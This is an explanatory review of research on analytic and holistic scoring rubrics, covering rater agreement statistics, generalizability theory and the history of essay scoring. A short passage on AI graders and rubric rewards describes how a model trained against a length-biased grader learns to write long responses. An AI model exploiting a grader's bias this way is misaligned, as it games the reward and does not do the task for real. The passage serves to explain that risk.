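# Analytic and Holistic Scoring Rubrics: What Research on Human Raters Shows and What It Predicts for AI Graders and Rubric-Based Rewards

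## What are analytic and holistic rubrics, and how is a score judged?

A rubric is a written scoring guide that states which qualities count in a piece of work and what earns a high or a low score. Schools and examination boards have scored essays with rubrics for about a century, and AI developers now use them to grade what language models write. An analytic rubric asks the rater (the person who scores) for a separate score on each of several criteria, such as ideas or spelling, and a rule usually combines those scores into a total. A holistic rubric asks for one score for the whole work, and its description of each score level covers all the qualities together. Researchers have compared the two since the 1930s and have mostly argued about whether different raters would give the same scores and whether the scores mean what people take them to mean.

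### One essay scored both ways

Suppose a twelve-year-old writes this to the town council:

> The libary should open on Saturday. My sister and me share a room and she plays music so I cant study. Last Saturday nine people waited at the door because they thought it was open. It would cost money but the heating runs all weekend anyway for the pipes. Also books are free. Thats why you should open it.

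An analytic rubric might have four criteria, each worth up to five points. A rater could give 4 for ideas (the nine people at the door are real evidence, and the remark about the heating answers an obvious objection), 3 for organisation (the sentence about free books is out of place), 3 for wording and 2 for mechanics. The total is 12 out of 20.

A holistic rubric might have six levels. Level 4 could read: "The writer takes a clear position and supports it with relevant detail. Errors are noticeable but do not get in the reader's way." Level 3 could read: "The writer takes a position but supports it thinly, or makes errors that slow the reader down." A rater who reads the letter once quickly might well settle on 4. The child could not tell from that score that spelling is the weak spot.

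The analytic total depends on weights chosen in advance. The letter earns 16 out of 25 (64%) if ideas count double, but 14 (56%) if mechanics count double instead. Holistic raters also weigh one quality against another, but they do it in their heads, so the combination rule stays implicit, as *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) points out. A plain sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which is called compensatory aggregation. A tidy letter with thin ideas (2, 3, 3, 4) gets the same 12 as the library letter, though a holistic rater could judge it much worse.

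Holistic raters can also treat the same kind of error differently from one text to the next. *Evaluation*, a 1993 article for teachers of professional writing, describes a student who summarised a magazine article about Costa Rica and spelled the country "Casto Rico" throughout. This would appear on a list of errors as a spelling mistake, but one of the raters said it had seriously damaged her impression of the summary because the whole text was about the country.

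### The methods in between

Many scoring methods fall between a gut reaction and a tally of errors. In rough order from the holistic end:

| Method | What the rater looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided impression marking | The whole text, by the rater's own standards | One score |
| Global rating scale | The whole text or performance, on a numbered scale with brief labels or none | One score |
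| Holistic rubric | The whole text, against a description of each level | One score |
| Primary-trait scale | How well the text does the main thing its task required | One score |
| Analytic rating scales | Several broad qualities, each on its own scale | Several scores, often summed |
| Checklist | Many narrow features, each present or absent | Many yes/no verdicts, often summed |

Primary-trait scoring came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US testing programme, which also used holistic scoring and presence-or-absence checks. In *What We Know Now and How We Could Know More About Writing*, Brown, who directed the programme's publications, says the motive was that holistic scoring only ranks papers against each other, so even the top papers might be badly written. A primary-trait scale defines degrees of success at what a particular task demands of the writer. For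 the library letter, the trait might be persuading a council that has to find the money.

Researchers use the names of these methods inconsistently, largely because the methods differ in several ways and not everyone defines the names by the same difference. Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of Writing Ability in Secondary Education*, distinguish what the rater judges (the whole text or aspects of it) from what the rater reports (one score or several). A scale fits neither of the usual labels if raters judge the text as a whole but report separate scores for content, style and correctness, and Schipolowski and Böhme call such scales "semi-holistic". Carr (2000), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, also distinguishes general scales from scales made for one kind of task, as in primary-trait scoring.

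Other writers define holistic scoring differently. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, count a score as holistic only if it comes from two or more independent ratings, which rules out a teacher marking alone. The composition researcher Charles Cooper, writing in 1977, called any procedure holistic if it did not count features, and so included methods that, as *Evaluation* notes, others would call analytic. The meaning of "analytic" also varies. In Schipolowski and Böhme's study it meant 14 yes/no criteria, in effect a checklist, while elsewhere it often means a handful of rating scales. When two studies of "analytic" and "holistic" scoring reach opposite results, it is worth checking what the raters did.

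### Where the methods came from

British examiners were concerned about the marking of essays well before American researchers studied the problem. Haswell and Elliot report that around 1934 Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten teachers mark 75 essays by impression and a matched set of 75 on a weighted analytic scale. From 1940, the county of Devon averaged four teachers' quick impression marks for each essay in its secondary-school entrance examination. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran that examination, preferred impression marking for selecting pupils but conceded that analytic marking was better for teaching them.

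The best-known demonstration of disagreement came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, natural scientists, lawyers and business executives. The readers sorted the papers into nine grades by general merit, with no definition of merit to follow. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

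More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to a single reader. The rest reflected a core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought". Diederich and colleagues found these patterns using factor analysis, which here identifies groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They used the readers' comments to name the qualities behind the five schools: ideas, form, flavor (roughly, style and personality), mechanics and wording.

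Paul Diederich later used these results to build an analytic scale. Teachers scored eight criteria at up to five points each, then weighted and summed the scores. Critics have since blamed the 1961 study for reducing writing to a few traits. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, admits he was one of them, and argues that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for settling their differences, not to reduce a paper to a single number. The study also supported holistic scoring. Haswell and Elliot point to a table near the end of the report in which the factors correlate with one another and one broader factor accounts for the overlap. They interpret that broader factor as the holistic score.

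*Evaluation* objects that the .31 poorly represents holistic scoring in general, because the readers were so varied and had no instructions. That seems right, since ETS's own abstract says the study aimed to reveal the differences that exist in "uncontrolled grading". *Evaluation* reports a reliability of about .72 when four experienced university writing teachers scored 55 summaries with a shared holistic guide. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the guide, because the four teachers also shared a profession.

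Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman kept the single overall judgement but used more readers. Their book *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966) tested whether the College Board's English Composition Test, which relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, measured writing ability. They needed a trustworthy score from actual essays to compare with the test results. According to Haswell and Elliot, each student wrote five essays and five readers scored each essay on a three-level scale, so each student's result was based on 25 quick readings. The researchers found that this kind of reading was reliable and that an essay added information the objective questions missed.

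Much of this success is arithmetic. If any two readers correlate at *r*, the average of *k* readers should correlate with the average of another *k* like them at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With Diederich's .31, five readers per paper give about .69 and ten give about .82. No individual reader has become any more consistent; their private preferences partly cancel out. A high figure for a pooled score therefore says little about what one rater with the same rubric would achieve.

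### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters order or score the same pieces of work. Researchers measure it with several statistics, and these can give very different answers. Take two raters and five essays:

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between A and B is exactly 1. Correlation compares each score with that rater's own average, so B's severity (a steady tendency to score lower than others do) doesn't affect it. Exact agreement, the share of essays that both raters score the same, is zero. If the pass mark is 3, essay 4 passes with A and fails with B.

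The correlation is enough for picking the best two essays, where either rater will do, but not for applying a pass mark or tracking a student's progress. In Brown's example, a student's paper gets a 5 in a September scoring session and a later paper gets a 6 in May. The rise may reflect a change in the raters' standard rather than in the writing.

People who work on assessment sometimes confuse these statistics. Carr repeats an argument that a reliability coefficient of .70 means only 49% agreement between raters. But .49 is the square of .70, and it measures shared variance, which is how much of the variation in one rater's scores a straight line could predict from the other's. Two raters can share 100% of their variance without ever agreeing, as raters A and B do.

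Exact agreement has a weakness of its own, which is that raters sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 essays and give the same verdict on 86. If each had handed out passes at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 82 (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (.86 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about .22, which looks much less impressive than 86%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A and B, always one point apart, have a kappa of −.25. Many studies of essay scoring use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights, where the penalty grows with the square of the gap, A and B have a weighted kappa of about .68.

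The instructions to raters can also affect these figures. In 1950 Ann Coward of ETS ran what Haswell and Elliot call the first American comparison of analytic and holistic scoring. Coward told the holistic raters to use the whole ten-point scale and to place most papers near the middle, but gave the analytic raters no such rule. Haswell and Elliot suspect that those instructions partly shaped the resulting correlations.

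### Validity

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, as two people would if they scored essays by counting words. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct, the ability or quality it is meant to capture. A correlation with writing ability is not enough to establish validity, because, as Brown notes, the number of bathrooms in a student's home also correlates with writing ability.

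The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out part of what it should measure, as when a multiple-choice test of writing requires no writing. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary with something outside the construct. Hartog and Rhodes's analytic scale and Diederich's both gave points for handwriting. That makes sense if neat handwriting is part of what the school wants to assess, but very little sense if the construct is the ability to argue. A rubric that scored the library letter on spelling and handwriting alone would have both problems.

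Analytic rubrics can leave out part of what makes a piece of writing good (underrepresentation), because nobody can list all of it in advance. With holistic rubrics, the concern is more that raters may bring in considerations of their own that the score doesn't reveal. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* cites repeated findings that a single mark hides differences in how markers use the criteria. Asking for separate scores doesn't always prevent this, because a rater's general impression can influence all of them (the halo effect).

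Both threats also apply to an AI grader, a language model that scores work. Typically, a program gives the grader the task, a response and a list of criteria, all together or one criterion at a time. The grader judges each criterion, often as just met or not met, and the program combines the judgments into one number, such as the weighted share of criteria met. Developers can use that number as a training reward, known as a rubric reward. The model in training writes several responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the list for the library letter left out whether the argument would persuade a council, the model would get no direct reward for persuading one. If the grader tended to mark criteria as met whenever a letter was long, the model would learn to write long letters.

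## Do raters agree more when they score by criteria?

Raters sometimes agree more when they score by criteria, but the improvement is usually small, and studies comparing the two methods conflict. Training raters and giving them sample texts seem to improve agreement at least as much as asking for separate scores.

### Why criteria ought to help

The case for criteria rests on averaging. Every score contains some error, which here means whatever would change with another rater or another reading. A rater who scores the library letter on four criteria makes four errors. If they are unrelated, some will be too generous and others too harsh, and they will partly cancel in the mean. Write *s*² for the variance of the error in one score and *r* for the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. The mean of *k* criterion scores then has an error variance of

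*s*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

The formula comes from adding the *k* error variances to the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances between errors, each equal to *rs*², and dividing by *k*². With four criteria and unrelated errors (*r* = 0), the error variance falls to 25% of a single score's. If *r* is 0.6, it falls only to 70%. Adding more criteria then barely helps, since fourteen would bring it to 63% and no number could bring it below 60%. Errors usually correlate, because a rater who is severe or dislikes a text tends to give it lower scores on every criterion.

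Averaging also shrinks the real differences between texts, because few writers are equally good at everything. Reliability depends on how large the real differences are compared with the errors, so averaging criterion scores improves it only if a rater's errors correlate less strongly across criteria than the qualities themselves do. Suppose a single score has a reliability of .50 and the four qualities being scored correlate at .8. The mean of four scores has a reliability of .77 if the errors are unrelated, .55 if they correlate at .6, and .50 if they correlate at .8. These figures also depend on each criterion score being as accurate as one overall score, and a hurried yes or no on vocabulary may well be less accurate.

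Reviews of the research give this argument modest support. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, report that most of the assessments in Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of rubric studies fell below the threshold for acceptable reliability. In a later review, Brookhart and Chen were more hopeful, provided that the criteria and level descriptions were clear and focused and the raters were adequately trained. Brookhart (2018), in *Appropriate Criteria*, reviewed rubrics from higher education and found no relationship between rubric type and study results. This is weak evidence that type makes no difference, because most of the rubrics were analytic and every study reported positive outcomes, which left little variation to explain.

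### Agreeing on the order and agreeing on the level

In Jönsson and Balan's own experiment, teachers agreed more often when they graded analytically. They randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two groups that graded the English of the same four twelve-year-olds, each of whom had written four texts. The 13 teachers in the analytic group received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each text, and gave each pupil an overall grade at the end. The 11 in the holistic group received all sixteen texts at once and gave only the overall grades. Pairs of teachers in the analytic group gave a pupil the same overall grade 66% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs in the holistic group (kappa .60 and .41).

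"Analytic" here meant grading each assignment separately. Teachers did not have to give separate scores for ideas or spelling, so the result supports dividing up a large body of work more than dividing up the judgement of one text. The analytic teachers had also known the texts for longer, which may explain part of the gap. Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic?*, ran a similar experiment with 74 teachers, some grading English and others mathematics. Analytic grading again produced more agreement in both subjects, but the effect was weaker in mathematics and statistically significant only in English.

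In the 2018 experiment, the analytic and holistic groups differed much less in how consistently their teachers ranked the pupils than in how consistently they graded them. The average rank correlation between two teachers was .97 in the analytic group and .94 in the holistic group. If a difference of one grade counts as agreement, agreement on grades was 94% in the analytic group and 90% in the holistic group. High rank correlations are easy to get with only four pupils of varied ability. Still, teachers in both groups largely agreed on which pupils wrote better and gave similar reasons, but they disagreed on what grade the writing deserved.

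Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, found a similar pattern with the usual kind of criteria. They randomly assigned 36 untrained undergraduates to one of three ways of scoring letters that Dutch primary-school pupils had written to a company about a problem with a promotion. One group gave each letter an overall score from 1 to 10, with five qualities in mind. Another answered 15 yes/no questions, such as whether the letter had a formal salutation, and counted the yeses. The third group compared each letter with five sample letters of rising quality and placed it on the same scale.

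The researchers estimated how consistently a single rater would order the letters. Consistency was higher with the checklist than with the overall score on one writing task (.64 against .48) and lower on the other (.54 against .60). None of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

Those figures don't include differences in severity, meaning how high or low each rater tends to score. These differences made up 35% of the variance in the overall scores but only 8% in the checklist scores. The 35% is a rough estimate because only 11 people gave overall scores, but a gap in this direction makes sense. Two people can easily disagree about what deserves a 7, but they have little room to disagree about whether a letter has a salutation. A school that applies a pass mark would benefit from the smaller differences in severity even if the checklist ranked the letters no better.

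### The total and its parts

The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare the holistic score with single criteria or with their total. In Schipolowski and Böhme's study of German eighth-graders, for example, one group of seven raters used a five-level holistic scale and another seven used the 14 yes/no criteria. For each of seven writing tasks, two raters from the same group independently scored about 200 texts.

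The median kappa for a single criterion was .46, and agreement on vocabulary was so poor that the researchers dropped that criterion from their later analyses. The holistic score had a median reliability of .69, and the sum of the 14 criteria had .73. (Both are intraclass correlations, which are roughly comparable with kappa here and also count differences in severity as disagreement.) The study can therefore be cited for either side, since a teacher giving feedback on grammar has to use scores with agreement of around .46, while a ministry that only wants the total can use one with a reliability of .73.

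Averaging across criteria raised reliability from .46 to .73, and the rise would probably have been larger if raters' errors on different criteria had been unrelated. For instance, with unrelated errors and underlying qualities that correlated at .5, fourteen criteria with a reliability of .46 each would give a total with a reliability of about .86. One scoring rule probably lowered the actual reliability. A text that failed on understanding the task automatically failed the other four content criteria, so one disagreement between raters could become five. The content subtotal was the least reliable of the three, at .60, compared with .63 for structure and .67 for language.

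Raters who can see the total can also undo some of the averaging. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, raters who ticked boxes without seeing the resulting grade agreed with each other more than raters who could see it, at least when the grading scheme was stringent. Perhaps the raters who saw the grade changed their ticks to match the one they had in mind.

When Klein and colleagues compared the two methods on science tasks in 1998, they found that analytic scores were somewhat more reliable but holistic scores were quicker to assign. A fair comparison might therefore be between one analytic rater and two holistic raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two holistic scores with a reliability of .69 has a reliability of about .82, which is higher than the .73 for the sum of 14 criteria. The result is similar for the Dutch letters, where Bouwer and colleagues estimate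 .65 and .75 for the average of two holistic raters on the two tasks, against .64 and .54 for one rater with the checklist. Adding a rater helps more than adding a criterion because a second rater's errors are largely independent of the first's, while a second criterion is scored by the same person, with the same severity and the same first impression of the text.

### Why holistic scoring sometimes does better

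Some comparisons favour holistic scoring. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (2007), Barkaoui had four teachers in Tunisia score 24 essays by learners of English, using a holistic scale and then a scale with several traits. The teachers agreed more with the holistic scale. However, with only four teachers, one unusual rater would affect three of the six pairs. All four also used the holistic scale first, so tiredness or memory of the essays could have affected the second round.

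Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of raters for writing assessment*, reached the same conclusion with 31 teachers in Istanbul, most of them new to teaching and none of them trained in scoring essays. Scores from two holistic raters correlated at .78, and scores from two analytic raters at .68. The holistic raters had no written rubric and gave their overall impression on a 24-point scale. The study is thin evidence that novices agree better without a rubric. The holistic pairs scored 64 essays and the analytic pairs scored a different 138. With samples that small, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in five even if the methods were equally reliable.

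The number of score levels can make either method look better. Schipolowski and Böhme's raters agreed exactly on 83% of the yes/no verdicts (the median across criteria) and on only 57% of the holistic scores. But raters are much more likely to match by chance when there are only two options, which is why the corresponding kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only .46. If a difference of one level counts as agreement, the holistic figure rises to 97%. Chance inflates that figure too, since two raters choosing at random on a five-level scale would come within one level of each other 52% of the time.

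Reliability also depends on how much the essays differ in quality. If the essays' true scores have a variance of 3 and the raters' errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 3/(3 + 1), or .75. If the same raters score a more uniform batch, with a true-score variance of 1, reliability drops to .50 even though they are just as accurate. Yes/no criteria are especially prone to this problem because nearly all essays may get the same score. Schipolowski and Böhme dropped one content criterion from their later analyses of the persuasive tasks for this reason.

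In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014), eight doctors watched videos of 22 trainee family doctors treating a simulated emergency patient. For each trainee, they filled in a checklist of critical decisions and rated overall performance from 1 to 10. The reliability of one doctor's score was .50 for the overall rating, compared with .30 for the checklist score on whether the trainee had done things correctly and .39 for the score on whether they had done them in time.

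Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that checklists in general are too unreliable and that more global scales should replace them, which goes further than their results support. The videos covered two emergencies in which live examiners had credited trainees with an average of 92% and 96% of the checklist, so there was little difference between trainees for the doctors to agree about. In another emergency on the same course, which the videos did not cover, the average was 40%. The doctors' different specialties may also have reduced agreement, since in discussions afterwards they disagreed about whether some items were relevant.

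The wider medical evidence shows hardly any difference between the two methods. Reviewers searched for studies published up to February 2013 and found 45 that used both a checklist and a global rating scale to assess health professionals in simulations, mostly of surgery and endoscopy. The pooled inter-rater reliability was .81 for checklists (21 studies) and .78 for global ratings (23 studies). The 95% confidence intervals, .75 to .85 and .71 to .83, largely overlap. These averages combine studies with very different tasks and raters, but they make it unlikely that either method is much more reliable in general.

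### Training, sample texts and experience

Schipolowski and Böhme's raters had about 80 hours of training for each scoring system. They scored between 40 and 60 practice texts for each task, and an expert led discussions of the texts on which they disagreed. Bouwer and colleagues' undergraduates started scoring with no training. Here is the reliability of one rater's scores in the two studies:

| Raters | One overall score | Sum of yes/no criteria |
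|---|---|---|
| Untrained undergraduates, two tasks (Bouwer and colleagues) | .48 and .60 | .64 and .54 |
| Students with about 80 hours of training, median of seven tasks (Schipolowski and Böhme) | .69 | .73 |

The trained raters' figures are about .15 higher than the untrained raters' averages, while the two scoring methods differ by only about .05. The comparison between raters is rough because the pupils, tasks and languages differed, and most of the trained raters had scored texts for large assessments before. But only the trained raters' figures count differences in severity as disagreement, so the real gap between trained and untrained raters is probably wider for overall scores.

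Training may also explain why criteria added so little in the German study. A checklist can give untrained raters a more uniform standard, but the trained holistic raters must already have shared much the same standard, because their results were almost the same whether or not the statistic counted differences in severity.

Training does not always improve agreement. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites two studies, by Weigle in 1994 and by Pufpaff, Clarke and Jones in 2015, in which training did not improve inter-rater reliability. Jönsson and Balan describe a 2011 study by Brimi in which teachers specifically trained to assess writing still gave the same work marks from 50 to 93 out of 100. "Training" can mean anything from a short talk about the rubric to weeks of scoring the same texts and debating the results, so some kinds probably work better than others.

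Sample texts are an easier way to give raters a shared standard. In Bouwer and colleagues' experiment, one group of undergraduates, who had no training, compared each letter with five samples and gave it one overall score. Differences in severity between raters made up only 8% of the variance in their scores, the same as for the checklist. So the checklist's main advantage over unaided overall scoring did not require separate criteria.

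Sample texts work less well for unfamiliar kinds of writing. In a follow-up study, Bouwer and colleagues gave ten raters 15 minutes of training and one of two sets of sample letters. I used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate single-rater reliability from their results. For letters written for the same task as the samples, it was about .70 and .67 for the two sets. Reliability was about as high for complaint letters on another topic, but fell to about .57 and .51 for letters of advice to another pupil. The raters always scored the advice letters last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

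An assessor's experience could matter more than the type of rubric, according to Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*. Over four years, two assessors independently scored each undergraduate essay. They used holistic descriptions of the levels for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62, and each assessor gave every essay both a holistic and an analytic score. The holistic and analytic scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than less experienced ones.

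The result on experience is useful, but the study is a weaker test of rubric type than its title suggests. An assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it criterion scores that amount to 50. The similarity of one person's two scores is also weak evidence about whether two people would agree more with one method than with the other.

If experience helps because assessors gradually learn their colleagues' standards, marking together might help them learn faster. In *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2025), six academics spent three days marking 25 bioscience essays as a group. They found it enjoyable and very valuable as professional development, but far too slow for routine marking.

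## How much error comes from raters, tasks and occasions?

Once raters have had training and a clear rubric, the choice of task usually causes more error than the choice of rater. A child may write a persuasive letter to the council one week and a dull story the next. Even perfect agreement among raters about the letter shows only how well the score describes that text. Schools and examination boards usually want to know how well the child writes in general, so they also have to consider how the score might change with another task or on another day.

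Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a statistical method for separating the sources of error in scores. Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term, while generalizability theory divides the error among raters, tasks, occasions and their combinations. Researchers can then predict how reliable a score would be with more raters, tasks or occasions. This account follows Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000).

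### Seven sources of variation

The simplest design is fully crossed, which means that everyone does every task and every rater scores everything. Suppose 100 twelve-year-olds each write the library letter, a story and a set of instructions, and the same four raters score all 300 texts. The 1,200 scores differ for seven reasons, and the theory estimates a variance for each:

| Source | Example | Error in a ranking? | Error against a fixed standard? |
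|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Some children write better than others across all tasks and raters | No | No |
| Task | Everyone finds the story harder | No | Yes |
| Rater | One rater is severe with everyone | No | Yes |
| Person by task | Amina is better at letters, Ben at stories | Yes | Yes |
| Person by rater | One rater likes Amina's style, whatever she writes | Yes | Yes |
| Task by rater | One rater is severe only with stories | No | Yes |
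| Residual | One rater misreads one text, and anything else left over | Yes | Yes |

Researchers estimate these variances by comparing averages. For example, if the children's averages over the four raters fall in a different order for the story than for the letter, the person-by-task variance is large. The school wants to measure the person variance, which is how much the children would differ if the school could average their scores over every task and rater it would accept.

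The last two columns differ because errors that affect everyone equally, such as a rater's severity, leave the ranking unchanged. The theory therefore has two coefficients. Write V for a variance, *T* for the number of tasks and *R* for the number of raters. The generalizability coefficient, for ranking people, is

Eρ² = V(person) / [V(person) + V(person × task)/*T* + V(person × rater)/*R* + V(residual)/(*TR*)].

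The dependability coefficient, Φ, is for comparing people with a fixed standard. It has the same form as Eρ², but its denominator also includes V(task)/*T* + V(rater)/*R* + V(task × rater)/(*TR*), so it can never be higher.

### Why more raters cannot remove task error

Suppose the variances are 0.40 for person, 0.25 for person by task, 0.03 for person by rater and 0.32 for the residual. With one task and one rater, the generalizability coefficient is 0.40/1.00, or .40. Three more raters divide the person-by-rater variance and the residual by four but leave the person-by-task variance as it was:

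0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.0075 + 0.08) = .54.

Three more tasks, with a single rater, divide the person-by-task variance and the residual by four:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.0625 + 0.03 + 0.08) = .70.

Both designs require four readings per child, but adding tasks raises the coefficient far more than adding raters. Even with an unlimited number of raters, the coefficient for one task could not exceed 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25), or 0.62, because they would all be reading the same letter. The same limit would apply to a perfectly consistent AI grader.

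To work out Φ, suppose also that the variances are 0.10 for task, 0.08 for rater and 0.02 for task by rater. Φ is then .33 for one task and one rater, .46 for one task and four raters, and .59 for four tasks and one rater. With four tasks and one rater, the rater's severity is a larger share of the remaining error than with one task and one rater, because it affects all four texts.

Inter-rater reliability can be much higher than either coefficient. If two raters score everyone on the same task, their scores correlate at about (0.40 + 0.25)/1.00, or .65, because both raters see that Amina is good at letters. The correlation counts the person-by-task variance as a real difference between children. For the average of four raters, the figure is .88. An examination board could truthfully report a reliability of .88 for a score with a generalizability coefficient of .54. The .69 and .73 that Schipolowski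 and Böhme found for holistic scores and summed criteria also apply to one task at a time.

### Tasks and raters in practice

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed a science assessment in which Californian pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. They tested rocks at one station to identify an unknown rock, and lake water at another to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every answer from 0 to 4.

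Differences between pupils made up 29% of the variance in a single score, and the person-by-task interaction made up 48%. The rater, person-by-rater and task-by-rater variances together came to less than 1%. With these figures, two raters scoring the same task would correlate at about .84. But one rater's score for one task has a generalizability coefficient of .32, and unlimited raters would raise it only to .38. Brennan calculates that five tasks with three raters each give a coefficient of .73, while ten tasks with one rater give .82 and need 10 readings per pupil instead of 15.

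Shavelson and colleagues found the same pattern in four other sets of data, including one on Marine Corps riflemen who did 35 tasks such as installing a telephone and giving CPR. Across the five sets, the person-by-task interaction accounted for 48% to 82% of the variance, and the variance from raters was negligible. Pupils' results varied considerably even across similar tasks, which were six versions of one electrical puzzle in which they had to work out what was inside a sealed box.

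Raters probably agreed so well because the rubrics were specific and the raters were well trained, as Brennan suggests. The Marine Corps examiners only had to mark each step of a job right or wrong, while essays leave more room for disagreement.

Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, had 67 Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 write twelve texts each. There were three topics in each of four genres: persuasive letters, argumentative essays, adventure stories and personal stories. Three student teachers scored each text holistically by comparing it with a sample of average quality. The variance in a single score divided up as follows:

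| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Pupil | 10% |
| Genre | 11% |
| Pupil by genre | 4% |
| Topic within a genre | 2% |
| Pupil by topic | 19% |
| Rater, including severity on particular topics | 18% |
| Pupil by rater, and residual | 36% |

Raters caused much more error here than in the science assessment, but Bouwer and colleagues still conclude that adding tasks is more efficient than adding raters. The formula supports this conclusion because each new task also adds ratings, which reduces the residual error too.

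The average correlation between a pupil's scores on two randomly chosen texts, each scored by one rater, would be about .10, not .32 as the study reports. The .32 is the square root of the pupils' 10% share of the variance, and it measures how closely one score follows the pupil's general level.

Genre matters most when generalising beyond a single genre. Twelve texts spread over the four genres, each scored by two raters, give a coefficient of .71 for ranking pupils on writing in general. If all twelve were in one genre, the coefficient would be .58, because averaging over texts in the same genre does not reduce the pupil-by-genre variance. The main effect of genre is harder to interpret because raters compared each text with a sample for its own task, so a slightly weak sample could have made a whole genre look easy.

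Experienced teachers also scored the persuasive letters. Differences in severity accounted for 18% of the variance in their scores, against 24% for the student teachers, but pupil-by-topic variance accounted for 30%, against 23%. Their scores were hardly better evidence of how well a pupil writes such letters than the student teachers' scores were.

Other research mostly agrees that tasks matter more than raters. Bouwer and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Huang in which the person-by-task interaction accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance scores, and differences in task difficulty for about a tenth. In Schoonen's *Generalizability of writing scores* (2005), 89 pupils each wrote four essays. Five raters scored each essay for two qualities, content and organisation and language use, both holistically and analytically. Tasks contributed more variance than raters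 overall, but both effects depended heavily on the scoring method and on which quality the raters were judging.

Swartz, Hooper and colleagues (1999), in *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Reliability of Writing Scores*, ran two studies of how the number of raters and the kind of decision affect the reliability of holistic and analytic scores. Reliability fell with fewer raters and was lower for absolute decisions than for rankings. Both results follow from the formulas of generalizability theory, so they don't help much in choosing between the two kinds of rubric.

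### Error hidden in a single sitting

Pupils usually do each task only once, and an analysis of a single sitting cannot separate lasting strengths and weaknesses from day-to-day variation. A person-by-task variance of 48% may reflect lasting differences, such as being good with rocks and bad with water, but a pupil who did badly at the water station might have done well there a week later.

Shavelson and colleagues separated the two explanations for 26 pupils who did two science experiments in May and again in October. The pupils tested which paper towel held the most water and investigated which surroundings sow bugs prefer. Lasting person-by-task differences made up 32% of the variance. The interaction of person, task and occasion made up another 59%, as some pupils did better with the towels on one occasion and with the bugs on the other, while others did the reverse. When a separate analysis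 of 50 pupils from the same project left out occasions, the person-by-task interaction appeared to account for 82% of the variance.

In 1997 Cronbach and three colleagues, including Brennan, pointed out that this mixture could mislead test designers. A re-analysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), supported them. If pupils are consistently better at some kinds of task than others, a designer can reduce error by grouping similar tasks and choosing some from each group. This doesn't reduce the error that arises when a pupil does the same task well in May and badly in October.

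Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error, while repeating one task reduces only the second. Based on the variances from the 26 pupils, the error variance for ranking is 1.89 with one task on one occasion. It falls to 0.21 with ten tasks on the same occasion, but only to 0.77 with one task on ten occasions. These figures assume that pupils don't have good and bad days that affect all their work. The estimate for that effect was zero, but it comes from only 26 pupils and two occasions.

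The Dutch study of genre has the same problem. The pupils wrote on three occasions, producing one text in each genre every time, so a new topic always meant a new day. Some of the 19% attributed to pupil by topic may reflect the day rather than the topic. Brennan adds a second kind of occasion, the rating session, because a rater's standards may shift from one session to the next.

### Does the rubric change the error?

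Two experiments report separate variances for holistic and analytic scores, with nearly opposite results. In Bouwer and colleagues' 2023 experiment, untrained undergraduates scored Dutch pupils' letters. In Sarı's 2024 study, *Investigating the quality of a high-stakes EFL writing assessment procedure*, ten experienced instructors at a Turkish university scored a narrative and an opinion essay by each of 16 learners of English, 32 essays in all. They scored all the essays holistically and, three weeks later, on an analytic scale with points for content, organisation, grammar, vocabulary and mechanics.

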